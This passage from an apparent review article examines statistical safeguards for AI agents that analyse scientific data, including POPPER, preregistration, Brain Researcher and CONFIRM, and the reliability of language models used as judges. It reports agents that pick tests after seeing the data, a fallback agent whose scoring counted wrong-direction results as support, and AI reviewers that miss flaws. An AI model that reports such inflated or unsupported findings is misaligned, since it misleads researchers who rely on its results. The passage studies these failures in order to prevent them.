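The proof does not require the agent to plan its tests in advance or to run a fixed number of them. But its result holds only if the language model satisfies the three assumptions in practice.

### Results on shuffled data

Huang and colleagues measured the Type I error rate by shuffling data columns to remove any real relationship, so every hypothesis should have failed. They measured power on the original data with hypotheses they took to be true. One benchmark had 86 hypotheses from published work in sociology, economics, biology, engineering, the humanities and research on science itself, so much of it lies outside biomedicine. The other two each had 20 genes that regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signal, according to an experiment that altered genes one by one. The table gives percentages at α = 0.1, mostly with Anthropic's Claude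 3.5 Sonnet. ReAct is a general method for coding agents with no special statistical safeguards.

| Method | Type I error: mixed fields | Type I error: IL-2 | Type I error: interferon | Power: mixed fields | Power: IL-2 | Power: interferon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| POPPER without relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 71.7 |
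| POPPER with Fisher's combined test | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| ReAct | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

ReAct made few false claims about genes because it made hardly any claims. POPPER found more than half of the real effects while keeping its error rate near the limit. Removing POPPER's relevance checker roughly quadrupled the error rate on IL-2. Many of the tests that the checker blocks must therefore have been misleading.

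POPPER's observed error rate of 10.3% is much higher than it should have been, although it is close to the 10% that the theory seems to predict. If all the p-values were valid and independent, and κ was 0.5 throughout, as in the published examples, POPPER would make a false claim about 1% of the time with up to three tests (the maximum on the mixed benchmark) and 1.8% of the time with up to five (the maximum for the gene hypotheses). Even if all three tests were copies of one valid test, the error rate would be only 5.4%. The higher observed rate suggests that some of the agents' p-values were too small, and that the conservative calibrator offset part of the error.

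A weaker model can exceed that margin. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate on the IL-2 hypotheses was 78.0% and power was 83.5%, so the verdict barely separated true hypotheses from false ones. OpenAI's o1 had an error rate of 3.1% but found only 33.6% of the real effects. These results are from 2025, developers have since replaced the models, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the formula was the same in every run, so the difference came from the p-values and tests each model supplied.

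Agents also change after testing. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proposes checking every new version before anyone uses it. A program runs the new version on freshly simulated data in which the null hypothesis is true. It accepts the version only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. The permitted risk of approving a bad version shrinks with each update, so the total risk stays at 0.5% however many updates follow. Together, the two limits keep the error rate of each decision at or below 5%.

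Sun and colleagues tried this on bioequivalence studies, which test whether a product delivers a drug to the body in the same way as a reference product. The error rate reached 9.8% without validation and stayed at or below 4.5% with it. But the guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. Statisticians can simulate a bioequivalence study fairly realistically, but it is much harder to simulate every way 22 biological tables might look if a gene had no effect on IL-2.

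In a small study, Huang and colleagues compared POPPER with nine computational biologists, who each tested two IL-2 hypotheses using the same data, for a total of nine true and nine false ones. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Jin (2025), in *POPPER*, slides for a talk on the system, reports error rates of 11.1% and 22.2%, a difference of one hypothesis, and power of 66.7% for both. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many tests. Two of the nine participants described themselves as beginners in statistical testing, so the study supports the claim about speed better than the claim about matching experts.

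### Relevant is not the same as implied

The implication assumption is hard to satisfy. One run that Huang and colleagues present as a success concerned LCP2, another gene that regulates IL-2. In the first round, the execution agent printed a shortened list of genes that omitted LCP2 and wrongly concluded that the data were missing. The second test gave p = 1 and the third p = 0.094, which left the running product at 0.41. The fourth compared LCP2's activity in three immune tissues with that in 51 others. It gave p = 0.00008, an e-value of about 56, raising the product to 22.68.

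Many genes are more active in immune tissue, and most of them do not regulate IL-2, so this test could easily have given the same result if LCP2 had no effect on IL-2. In a run on a different gene, RAB39A, the design agent rejected the same kind of test for this reason. In the LCP2 run, the execution agent had also printed all 54 tissues in order of LCP2 activity before it decided which ones to count as immune. POPPER restricts what the design agent sees, but the execution agent can still look at the data before choosing how to test them.

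The relevance checker did not catch the problem, possibly because it was instructed to score tests on strength of evidence, mechanistic connection and predictive value. High activity in immune tissue is relevant to a claim about an immune signal, so a high score is reasonable. But the proof has a stricter requirement, that the test should find nothing if the claim is false. Three of the paper's authors rated 90 proposed tests on the same scale and judged 77% strongly relevant, compared with 85% for the checker.

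Huang and colleagues also sorted 128 failed runs by cause, using o1 to label them and checking 30 labels by hand. The most common cause, at 35.9%, was misinterpreting a p-value, including failing to notice that it was invalid. Another 28.1% involved tests too weak to settle the question, 17.2% broke the implication assumption and 8.6% contained errors in carrying out the test. The researchers found no signs of p-hacking. In a false positive for RAB39A, the design agent proposed looking for variants near the gene that affect traits related to IL-2, but the execution agent tested whether variants affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The resulting p-value was very small but had no bearing on IL-2.

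### Reused and remembered data

Jin's slides state the assumption about earlier data more plainly than the paper does, saying that POPPER should not reuse data between rounds. But in a run on the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the GTEx table, and three of them tested, in different ways, whether GRAP2 and IL-2 are active in the same tissues. The p-values were 0.031, 0.183, 0.028 and 0.056, and the product of the e-values was 20.94, enough to validate the hypothesis.

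Multiplying the e-values treats these results as separate pieces of evidence. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives a safer rule for a fixed set of tests: the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however closely the tests are related. For GRAP2, the average is about 2.3, far short of 10.

The harm from counting the same test repeatedly grows with the number of rounds. If an agent ran one valid test and counted it n times with κ = 0.5, it would reject at p ≤ 0.25 × 10^(−2/n). The error rate is 9.95% with five copies, just under the 10% limit, and 11.6% with six. It approaches 25% as the number of copies grows. POPPER's limit of five tests therefore gives some protection against repetition, but an agent allowed more tests would lose that protection.

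Public databases raise a different problem, because their contents may be in the model's training data. GTEx and the GWAS Catalog have been available for years, and many papers discuss what they contain. A design agent that cannot query a table may still have learned from those papers that ZAP70 is active in T cells, and propose a test that is likely to succeed. The data would then have influenced the choice of test indirectly. The shuffled experiments cannot measure this effect, because what the model learned about the real data does not help it predict shuffled data.

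### Accumulating a confounded result

Shuffling also removes confounding. In the real GTEx data, two genes can be active in the same tissues only because both are active in immune cells and some tissues contain more of those cells. A correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 could then be real even if GRAP2 had no influence on IL-2, and its p-value would be valid as a test of correlation but not as a test of regulation.

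POPPER combines such results like any others. If the same confounder produces p = 0.01 in two separate datasets, each gives an e-value of 5 and the product is 25, so new data do not help if they share the bias. A harder test would run POPPER on the original, unshuffled tables, using genes that laboratory experiments have found do not affect IL-2. Its error rate on this test could be much higher than 8.2%, and the published experiments cannot rule this out.

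POPPER also controls the error rate for only one hypothesis at a time, so testing many hypotheses brings back the multiple-testing problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two remedies, but did not test them. One is a Bonferroni correction across the hypotheses. The other, called e-BH, controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the final e-values of M hypotheses from largest to smallest and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the kth e-value is at least M/(αk). Unlike the multiplication of e-values within a run, e-BH remains valid if the hypotheses share data, but it needs a valid e-value for each one.

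### Support is not verification

Fa and Culjak (April 2026) raise a more basic objection in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They argue that a significant result in existing data does not verify a scientific claim, however carefully an agent controls its error rate. In their view, agents' findings in empirical science should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

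They contrast this work with software, where coding agents have done well. A programmer can check each version of a program against a specification and a set of tests, and each failure narrows the range of possible solutions. An agent analysing a fixed dataset can keep changing its exclusions, models and statistical tests without producing a new measurement, so more analysis mostly adds plausible explanations. An experiment can eliminate some of these explanations if they predict different results.

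To show how easily agents can produce conflicting analyses, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey data from 2017–2018. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. The first reported that scores on a 27-point depression scale were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported essentially no difference (p = 0.855).

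The demonstration is weaker than it looks. The first agent's estimate of −0.0045 per 1 nmol/L lies inside the second agent's confidence interval of −0.0050 to 0.0060, so the two results are compatible and the second is less precise. Much of the difference also came from the prompts. The first agent was instructed to use the survey's sampling weights and adjust for several confounders, while the second was instructed to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The experiment shows that agents can produce respectable-looking analyses when told to, but it cannot show how often they would do so unprompted.

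Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first standard" that would require a serious attempt to refute every claim made with an agent's help. The agent that produced an analysis should also look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose confounding, selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require code that others can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, but if agents make analysis almost effortless, the same is true of these checks.

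Fa and Culjak credit POPPER with showing that agents can do adversarial work, but criticise it for reanalysing existing databases instead of designing new experiments. They cite the RAB39A error as an example of what can go wrong. POPPER also tries to falsify the null hypothesis rather than the researcher's claim, so a low p-value counts in the claim's favour. Passing its tests therefore shows much less than surviving a search for errors would. A test that finds no support for the claim (p = 1) only halves the running product, and a single later result of p = 0.0625 reverses that loss.

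The proposed standard also needs error control. As with the 20 blood markers, the more checks an agent runs on a true claim, the more likely it is that one will fail by chance. An agent told to disprove a claim could also keep running checks until one fails. Fa and Culjak do not say how many failed checks should lead reviewers to reject a finding, or how reviewers should weigh a strong check against a weak one. Sequential methods could help, provided that the agent specifies in advance which result would count against the claim.

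### A shuffled control and a second cohort

OpenScientist's blood cancer study came closer to this standard than POPPER's experiments did. Roberts and colleagues first gave the agent gene data from 99 samples, ranging from healthy plasma cells through two precursor stages to active multiple myeloma. It proposed four hypotheses, which they then asked it to test on 162 samples from an external cohort at the Mayo Clinic and on a dataset of the same size in which they had shuffled the disease labels. They did not tell the agent that the labels were shuffled.

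The external cohort led OpenScientist to reject its own idea that the decisive change happens between the two precursor stages. In that cohort, 268 genes differed between those stages, but 615 differed between healthy cells and the first precursor. The shuffled data gave the same ordering, with 27 genes against 112. Roberts and colleagues treat this agreement as a replication and a real biological insight, but shuffled labels contain no information about disease, so they cannot replicate a fact about it. The agreement suggests that something else may have produced the ordering in both datasets, such as the number of samples at each stage, since differences are easier to detect in larger groups.

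The control was more reassuring about the hypothesis that cells lose their ability to cope with misfolded proteins as the cancer develops. Two genes involved in that ability changed with disease stage in the external cohort, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.001, while the corresponding p-values in the shuffled data were all above 0.2. Across all the comparisons between stages, OpenScientist found 6,653 differences in gene activity in the real data and 582 in the shuffled data. With a working correction for multiple testing, an analysis of shuffled data should usually find few or none, so the 582 differences suggest a problem with the analysis. The agent noticed that the shuffled dataset had an unusually weak signal, but recommended processing it differently "to recover biological signal". The shuffled data had no such signal, so an analyst who followed that advice might have kept reprocessing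 them until a false one appeared.

A second cohort solves the problem of reused data, because the agent states its hypotheses before it analyses the new samples. Another system, CONFIRM, has a fixed rule that a finding must replicate in this way before it can be reported. But patients within each cohort may differ in age, treatment or the mix of cells in their samples, and the same confounder can produce the same association in both. So neither cohort can show that the failing stress response drives the cancer. POPPER's gene hypotheses could be checked against better evidence, from experiments in which researchers switched genes on and off in human T cells and measured how much IL-2 or interferon-gamma the cells made.

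## The case for fixing the analysis plan before results are seen

POPPER lets an agent choose each test after seeing earlier results, and in the LCP2 run an agent saw the data before deciding which tissues counted as immune. If someone had listed the immune tissues beforehand, the data could not have influenced that choice. With pre-specification, the researcher fixes the hypothesis, variables, test and pass criteria before seeing results. An ordinary p-value then keeps its meaning, because the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. The researcher can still change the plan, but readers can see the change.

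Medicine has long required researchers to register clinical trials. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists took up preregistration, the public filing of a plan before data collection, after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies. Only 36% of the repeats found significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro (2026) reviews this history in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* and notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would explain this, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

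### What a plan has to fix

A usable plan settles every decision that the results might otherwise sway. Several such decisions went wrong when OpenScientist analysed SEABIRD, the Alzheimer's study. A plan for that analysis might have looked like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible entry for SEABIRD |
|---|---|
| Question | Which blood protein best predicts whether a brain scan will show amyloid? |
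| Cohort | Participants who had a scan; the conclusion applies only to them |
| Variables | Protein levels, and a positive or negative scan by the study's own threshold |
| Exclusions | Remove duplicate records; treat empty cells as missing, not as zero |
| Test | The same named model for every protein, adjusted for age and sex |
| Allowed alternatives | Repeat with the published scan threshold and report both results |
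| Success | The leading protein predicts significantly better than the runner-up in participants held back for this test |
| Failure | Any other result, including a significant difference in the opposite direction |

Without a failure criterion, an agent can describe almost any result as partial support. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also requires the plan to name a second cohort for replication and list every test the agent may run.

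### What a hash can prove

A content hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the plan produces a different string, so anyone who has the original hash can detect the change. Software can also enforce the plan. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), an experiment in software testing, used a command that ran only if the plan exactly matched the committed version. The researchers recorded departures from the plan in a log that allowed additions but no edits. When one run kept failing, they wrote down a stopping rule before the fifth attempt, and when that attempt also failed, they reported the result as missing.

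A matching hash shows only that the plan has not changed since someone computed the hash. Anyone who can replace both the plan and the stored hash can still hide a change, so an outside registry should keep a dated copy.

A hash also does not show what the analyst tried before sealing the plan. An analyst could test all 20 blood markers from the earlier example, find one with p = 0.02, write a plan for that marker and seal it. The hash would match, and the chance of a false finding would still be 64%. Sealing 20 plans and publishing only the successful one has the same effect, and an agent can write 20 plans quickly.

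Registries offer some protection. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes plans public after an embargo. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried first, which relies on their honesty. A log of every query to the dataset would be better evidence, if nobody could reach the data any other way.

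### Brain Researcher

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, built the most detailed system of this kind, Brain Researcher. It surrounds a coding agent with tools, rules and records for analysing brain-imaging data. The field has good reason to want one: when 70 teams analysed the same imaging dataset, no two used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially. In the full version of the process:

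1. The researcher states the question and defines the admissible analyses, such as which maps of the brain and which corrections for head movement the agent may use.
2. Software checks the plan against the data and a set of rules. A missing file that the analysis needs blocks the plan, while a disputed processing step may oblige the agent to run the analysis with and without it.
3. The researcher approves, changes or rejects the plan. A commitment card then records the claim, its scope, the allowed alternatives and the criteria for success and failure, along with a hash.
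4. The agent runs the analysis, and the system logs the code, outputs and failures.
5. A review layer checks the results. A claim card records the final claim, the checks it passed and failed, and one of six states.

| State | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The result holds in most admissible analyses, no single defensible choice reverses it, and it passes every check its wording requires |
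| Qualified | The result holds only under named conditions |
| Revised | After a failed check, the researcher changes the target, measurement or validation plan, and the new version passes the same rules |
| Blocked | Missing resources, low power or a design flaw prevents an exploratory result from counting as confirmed |
| Rejected | The claim fails the relevant statistical test, replication or support rule |
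| Deferred | The claim passes internal checks but still needs, for example, external replication |

The state assigned to a claim can hide a failed check. One sample claim card concerns a model that predicts behaviour from brain connectivity, the degree to which activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.190 with the real scores. After adjustment for demographics and IQ, the correlation fell to 0.105. That is 55% of its original size, and one of the checks required 70%. The card lists the claim as "accepted" and mentions the failed check in its description of the claim's scope. "Qualified" would have been a better label.

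### Exploring first, then freezing

Brain Researcher also lets an agent explore freely, but the researcher has to freeze the next analysis, called a successor, before anyone scores its data.

Chen and colleagues tried this on TRIBE, an AI model that predicts the brain's responses to sound, video and language. The agent compared how the model's representations of 15 pairs of sound categories changed from its early to its late layers. The researcher chose speech versus tools, which ranked third, and fixed the prediction that their representations would be closer together in later layers. Three new sets of 48 sounds supported the prediction. In a final test, the effect was in the predicted direction in three of four new sound collections, but the corrected p-value was 0.396 and the team recorded the outcome as inconclusive. An agent free to choose when to stop could have reported the three successes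 and left out the last test.

Freezing the analysis helped less in a second project, which used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public brain-imaging study. The agent tried 116 ways of predicting cognitive scores from connectivity, and the researcher then froze one workflow. Its median correlation was 0.332, against 0.235 for a reconstruction of a published method, and it did better in all ten repeated splits of the data. But the search and the comparison used the same cohort, so the workflow had been selected using the data that were later used to judge it. On four other outcomes, none of its advantages remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

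### How few plans were sealed

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they rarely used the full procedure. Of the six cases they list, only a demonstration on Neurosynth, a public database of published brain-imaging results, had a sealed commitment card. A fixed program ran that demonstration without a language model, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that it restrains an agent.

The TRIBE and Connectome projects froze their analysis plans partway through. The remaining three cases came from collaborating scientists, who had written their hypotheses into their own study protocols but had not sealed commitment cards. Two of the three followed rules set in advance. The third, on schizophrenia, was an audit of completed analyses.

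### One hypothesis, two answers

The schizophrenia audit covered 182 patients and 181 controls. An analysis with a single workflow had supported the main hypothesis, that schizophrenia changes connections between the brain's functional domains, such as vision and movement, more than connections within them. The agent then ran 480 versions of the analysis, combining four measures of connectivity with different corrections, classifiers and other choices. Only 24 of the combinations made a difference to this hypothesis, and 12 of those favoured it.

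All 12 used Pearson or Spearman correlation, which measure how closely two signals move together. The hypothesis held in every version with these measures. It failed in every version with partial correlation, which removes what two signals share with the rest of the brain, or mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships. Chen and colleagues could not tell why the measures disagreed. A researcher who fixed the plan in advance would have confirmed the hypothesis with Pearson correlation but not with partial correlation. In neither case would the researcher have selected a result, but someone reading only that study would not have known that the measures disagreed.

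The other two hypotheses were supported less often, in 18.8% and 26.0% of 384 versions. All three still received the state "qualified", because the rule requires only an identifiable group of analyses that supports the claim. This standard is lenient with so many versions to group, especially when the team applies it to finished results.

The audit also exposed a scoring error. After a server fault, the system fell back on a general-purpose coding agent, which counted every version with p < 0.05 as support, even when the difference ran the wrong way. As a result, support for the hypothesis appeared nearly universal. The automated review missed the error, and a human found it by inspecting the code, the outputs and a plot of all the results. The hypothesis had stated a direction from the start, but the scoring code ignored it. A plan therefore protects better if it includes the pass rule as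 code the agent must run.

Chen and colleagues added a check on direction and a warning for future fallbacks. They then tested the review layer on 60 short cases, and it passed none of the 16 invalid analyses. With only 16 such cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 19%. They also assembled the cases after finding the error, so the test cannot show whether the original version would have caught it.

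### Two claims that went no further

The second collaboration used brain scans from 138 people in a study of cocaine addiction. It tested five pre-specified links between connectivity and behaviour, each in 36 versions of the analysis. None came close to significance. The agent then screened 70 combinations of brain networks and outcomes, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. The strongest had a z-score of 2.18, or an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03. If the 70 tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would have a p-value that low about 87% of the time. An unconstrained agent could easily have reported the strongest result as a discovery, but Brain Researcher blocked the screen's results from counting as confirmed.

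Brain Researcher marked the five original claims "rejected", which is too strong. With 138 people, a test of a simple correlation has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.24 or more, so the study could have missed weaker links. Brain Researcher also turned the null result into a plan for a replication, which is more sensible.

The third collaboration combined 21 published studies on how people in different cultures think about others. The agent proposed an explanation based on where activity occurred in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The location shifted between Euro-American and East Asian groups by 19.5 mm when people thought about strangers and by 3.8 mm when they thought about people close to them. Brain Researcher blocked the claim because each subgroup had only six to eight entries, while guidance for this method recommends at least 17,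 and because the subgroups had used different kinds of task. A minimum sample size works well in an analysis plan because researchers can set it without knowing the result.

These cases show what the records can reveal, but they do not compare agents with fixed plans to agents without them, and neither do the paper's main benchmarks. In one benchmark, seven models answered 50 open-ended questions, and judges checked the sources they cited for their claims. The share of claims with a source that the judges could find and that supported the claim rose from 4.6% to 22.0% with Brain Researcher. That is a large improvement, but 78% of claims still failed. About half of the claims with Brain Researcher had no reference, and most of the sources the judges rejected were real but off-topic. The benchmark tested the whole system, including its database of research, so the gain does not show what effect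 sealing a plan has.

### The model and prompt as analytic choices

A plan that fixes only the statistics can leave many choices open when a language model produces the data, for instance by sorting free-text notes into categories. The model, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and the seed (the number that starts the random draws) can all change the categories and therefore the p-value. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) calls false conclusions that arise this way "LLM hacking", whether intended or not.

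Most of the evidence comes from outside biomedicine. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of social-science labelling, one model classed 37.1% of texts as opposed to abortion with one reasonable prompt and 53.9% with another. The share in the reference labels was 67.5%. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that very few papers reported how they turned a model's written answers into numbers or categories. In one paper, the researchers had rerun the model until it gave a number.

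An analysis plan for work that uses a language model needs to specify the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and a rule for handling unreadable answers. The same applies to agents that analyze data. Giving a dataset to two agents and reporting only the smaller p-value is p-hacking, even if each agent ran a single test.

### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistering these choices does not help much if the researcher has already tried them out on the same texts with the same model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah) suggests running the final analysis on a model that has not been released when the plan is registered, so that the researcher cannot tune prompts to it. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, preregisters it with a list of eligible future models, and uses the first eligible one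 to come out.

They tested this on two non-clinical tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews were AI-generated, although the reviews were written in 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change people's diets, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

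Most hacks that worked on one model failed on the next: 17 of 23 on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). The researchers also preregistered the experiment, as they recommend, on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. When the researchers added real effects to the diary data, the next model found them about as often as the same model did when rerun. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

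The diary result is close to what chance would produce. A model guessing at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such "hacks" would disappear on the next model by chance, compared with the 72.7% observed. Conventional statistical significance would require at least 59 out of 100. Only two results reached that threshold, both from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the next model scored 51% and 53% with the same settings. The experiment shows that lucky results tend not to repeat, but it offers little evidence about a prompt that biases most models in the same direction.

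The method also has limited use for ordinary biomedical datasets, because a new model gives fresh evidence only if it produces some of the data. If the plan specifies a logistic regression on an existing table of blood markers, the next model will run the same regression and get the same p-value, so a fresh test of that result requires data from new patients.

### Data that someone has already seen

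Preregistration protects best when the data do not exist yet. Most biomedical agents work on existing cohorts, which the researcher may have analysed before. The model may also remember published results, as with POPPER's public databases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out for their own public datasets. A plan based on either kind of prior knowledge would still have a valid hash.

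Vaccaro points out that researchers already preregister meta-analyses, which combine published results, because a plan limits later choices about which studies and outcomes to include. This is fair, but a plan limits only the choices made after it is sealed. Guarding against prior knowledge requires outcomes that neither the researcher nor the model has seen. The organisation that holds the data could release the outcome column only after it receives the plan, which would stop the researcher from looking early. The test would also need unpublished results or patients recruited after the model's training, so that the model could not have been trained on the outcomes.

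### Freezing a mistake

A plan fixed in advance can still be a bad one. For example, a plan to test whether GRAP2 and IL-2 are active in the same tissues would not distinguish regulation from a shared cell type. Some journals therefore review the plan before the results exist, a format called a registered report. Brain Researcher's rules catch some known errors at the same stage, but the scoring error shows that such rules miss problems nobody has thought of. Vaccaro would also let researchers depart from a plan they now consider poor, provided they disclose and justify the change.

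None of this settles a case like the schizophrenia study, where several good plans give conflicting results. Vaccaro suggests preregistering the whole set of analyses with a rule for combining them. Another option is to report an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported.

### Room to explore

Some of the most useful decisions in an analysis depend on looking at the data. Whoever wrote a plan for SEABIRD might not have anticipated duplicate records, and an agent that followed the plan strictly would then have counted some people twice. Researchers can avoid this particular problem by cleaning the data before they look at the outcome, since finding duplicates does not require knowing anyone's scan result.

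When the surprises are in the results themselves, Vaccaro recommends reporting them as exploratory and testing them in a new preregistered study. A plan can also have stages, with rules such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, make the task easier". Brain Researcher's successor analyses work in the same way.

The new test needs its own patient data. Suppose a study would have 80% power using all its participants. If the researchers explore the data from half of them and save the other half for the frozen test, that test has only about 51% power. A team studying a common disease can recruit more people or use another cohort, but for a rare disease there may be no other patients to recruit.

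## The case for separating the analysis from the decision to report

Even with a sealed plan, it remains open who should decide whether the results have met it. In the schizophrenia audit, Brain Researcher's automated review missed that the scoring code ignored the direction of the effect, and a human found the error. An agent that overlooks a confounder when it plans an analysis may well overlook it again when it reviews the result. Supporters of evaluator separation would therefore have something other than the agent that produced a finding decide whether to report it.

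Wei and colleagues take a strict version of this view. In CONFIRM, their system for brain-imaging research, a language model proposes the analyses, but no model decides what to report. The system may report a finding only if it passes fixed, coded checks called gates.

### What each evaluator sees

| Evaluator | What it usually has to go on |
|---|---|
| The agent itself (self-critique) | All of its own work, including its reasoning and failed attempts |
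| A second model as judge | Whatever someone passes to it, often only the report or a summary of the statistics |
| A panel of models | The same material, read by several models or by one model in several roles, with a voting rule |
| Fixed code | Named fields of the plan, the results and the log |
| A human reviewer | The report, plus the code and log if there is time to read them |

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* measured how much access to code and logs helps a model detect faults in AI-generated machine-learning projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each project contained a particular fault, which half of them did. It was right 51% of the time from the finished paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. With that access, it caught 67% of the projects where the best results were picked after the fact, up from 32%, while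 false alarms barely changed. Newer models would probably score higher.

### Language models as judges

Better information helps only if the judge uses it well. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and introduced a flaw into each with a small edit. Models saw each pair of designs in both orders and had to pick the sound one both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded 77.9% of the time. This probably understates its ability, because the researchers had removed pairs that other models found easy, and human validators considered only about 86% of the pairs valid.

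When the models erred, they tended to favour flawed designs that looked specific, conventional or transparent. One model preferred a design that leaked information because the design disclosed the leak. If judges treat biomedical findings the same way, a report could gain credit for mentioning a confounder without addressing it.

A judge may also recognise a problem but fail to act on it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models sometimes quoted evidence both for and against a claim but returned a one-sided verdict, even though they could have answered that the evidence conflicted. GeneBench-Pro found that agents running analyses also noticed problems without acting on them. POPPER's relevance checker had a different problem, since it was instructed to check whether a test was relevant, not whether the claim implied the test's result.

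Telling a model to check more carefully helps somewhat. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers. Two models caught 12.1% of them with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Both are older open-weight models, so these low rates are weak evidence about current models.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

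effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56 on one set of general preference questions, so the three were equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. They came from different companies and were each right more than 90% of the time, but they tended to fail on the same questions. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine members of a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

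A panel does better if its members pool their objections instead of voting. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and one version of GPT-5.5 produced 704 comments on the ten papers. If any single objection could block a finding, the panel might block nearly everything. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For example, one paper had lost its statements on preregistration and on having reported every measure, and no system flagged the omission.

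Human experts may be stricter than models. In *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026), both reviewed 60 claims about brain scans. The models gave higher marks for clarity, and the experts were generally more conservative. The study used expert review as its reference and models for large-scale screening. However, an agent can produce hundreds of claims in the time experts need to read a few. Code can check claims as fast as the agent produces them, and it applies the same rule every time.

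### A CONFIRM plan

CONFIRM starts with a question in plain English, such as whether the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is smaller in people with dementia. A language model turns the question into a plan:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | Difference in hippocampal volume between people with dementia and people with normal cognition |
| Direction | Smaller in dementia |
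| Covariates | Age, sex, total volume inside the skull, scan site and scanner |
| Discovery cohort | ADNI, a large Alzheimer's imaging study |
| Replication cohort | OASIS-3, a separate study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease |
| Search family | One declared comparison |
| Pass criteria | The thresholds for the five gates |

Software checks that the plan is complete, then locks and hashes it before reading any outcome data. Ordinary scripts fit the statistical models. The language model receives the results only to write a summary, and a further check removes any number in it that doesn't match the computed results.

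### The five gates

| Gate | What the hippocampus claim must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | The volume is significantly smaller in dementia after correction for every recorded test |
| Measured confounders | The plan adjusts for any recorded site, scanner, field-strength or software difference between the groups |
| Power | The study has at least 80% power to detect a reference effect, by default 0.3 standard deviations |
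| Analytic stability | At least 60% of the alternative analyses agree |
| Replication | OASIS-3 shows a difference in the same direction with p < 0.05 |

The first gate divides the significance level by the largest of three counts:

M_eff = max(M₀, M_history, M_observed)

M₀ is the number of tests in the plan, M_history is the number in the agent's log, and M_observed is the number of outcomes or brain regions the scripts actually tested. Suppose the plan has one test but, according to the log, the agent tried 40 before settling on the hippocampus. M_eff is then 40 and the threshold is 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. A p-value of 0.01 is above this threshold, though it would have passed if the agent had run only the planned test.

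The correction is reliable only if the log is complete. CONFIRM withholds a claim if the agent's method of selecting it is unknown, or if the selection used the full dataset. But neither the log nor a sealed plan shows tests that a researcher ran earlier in another program.

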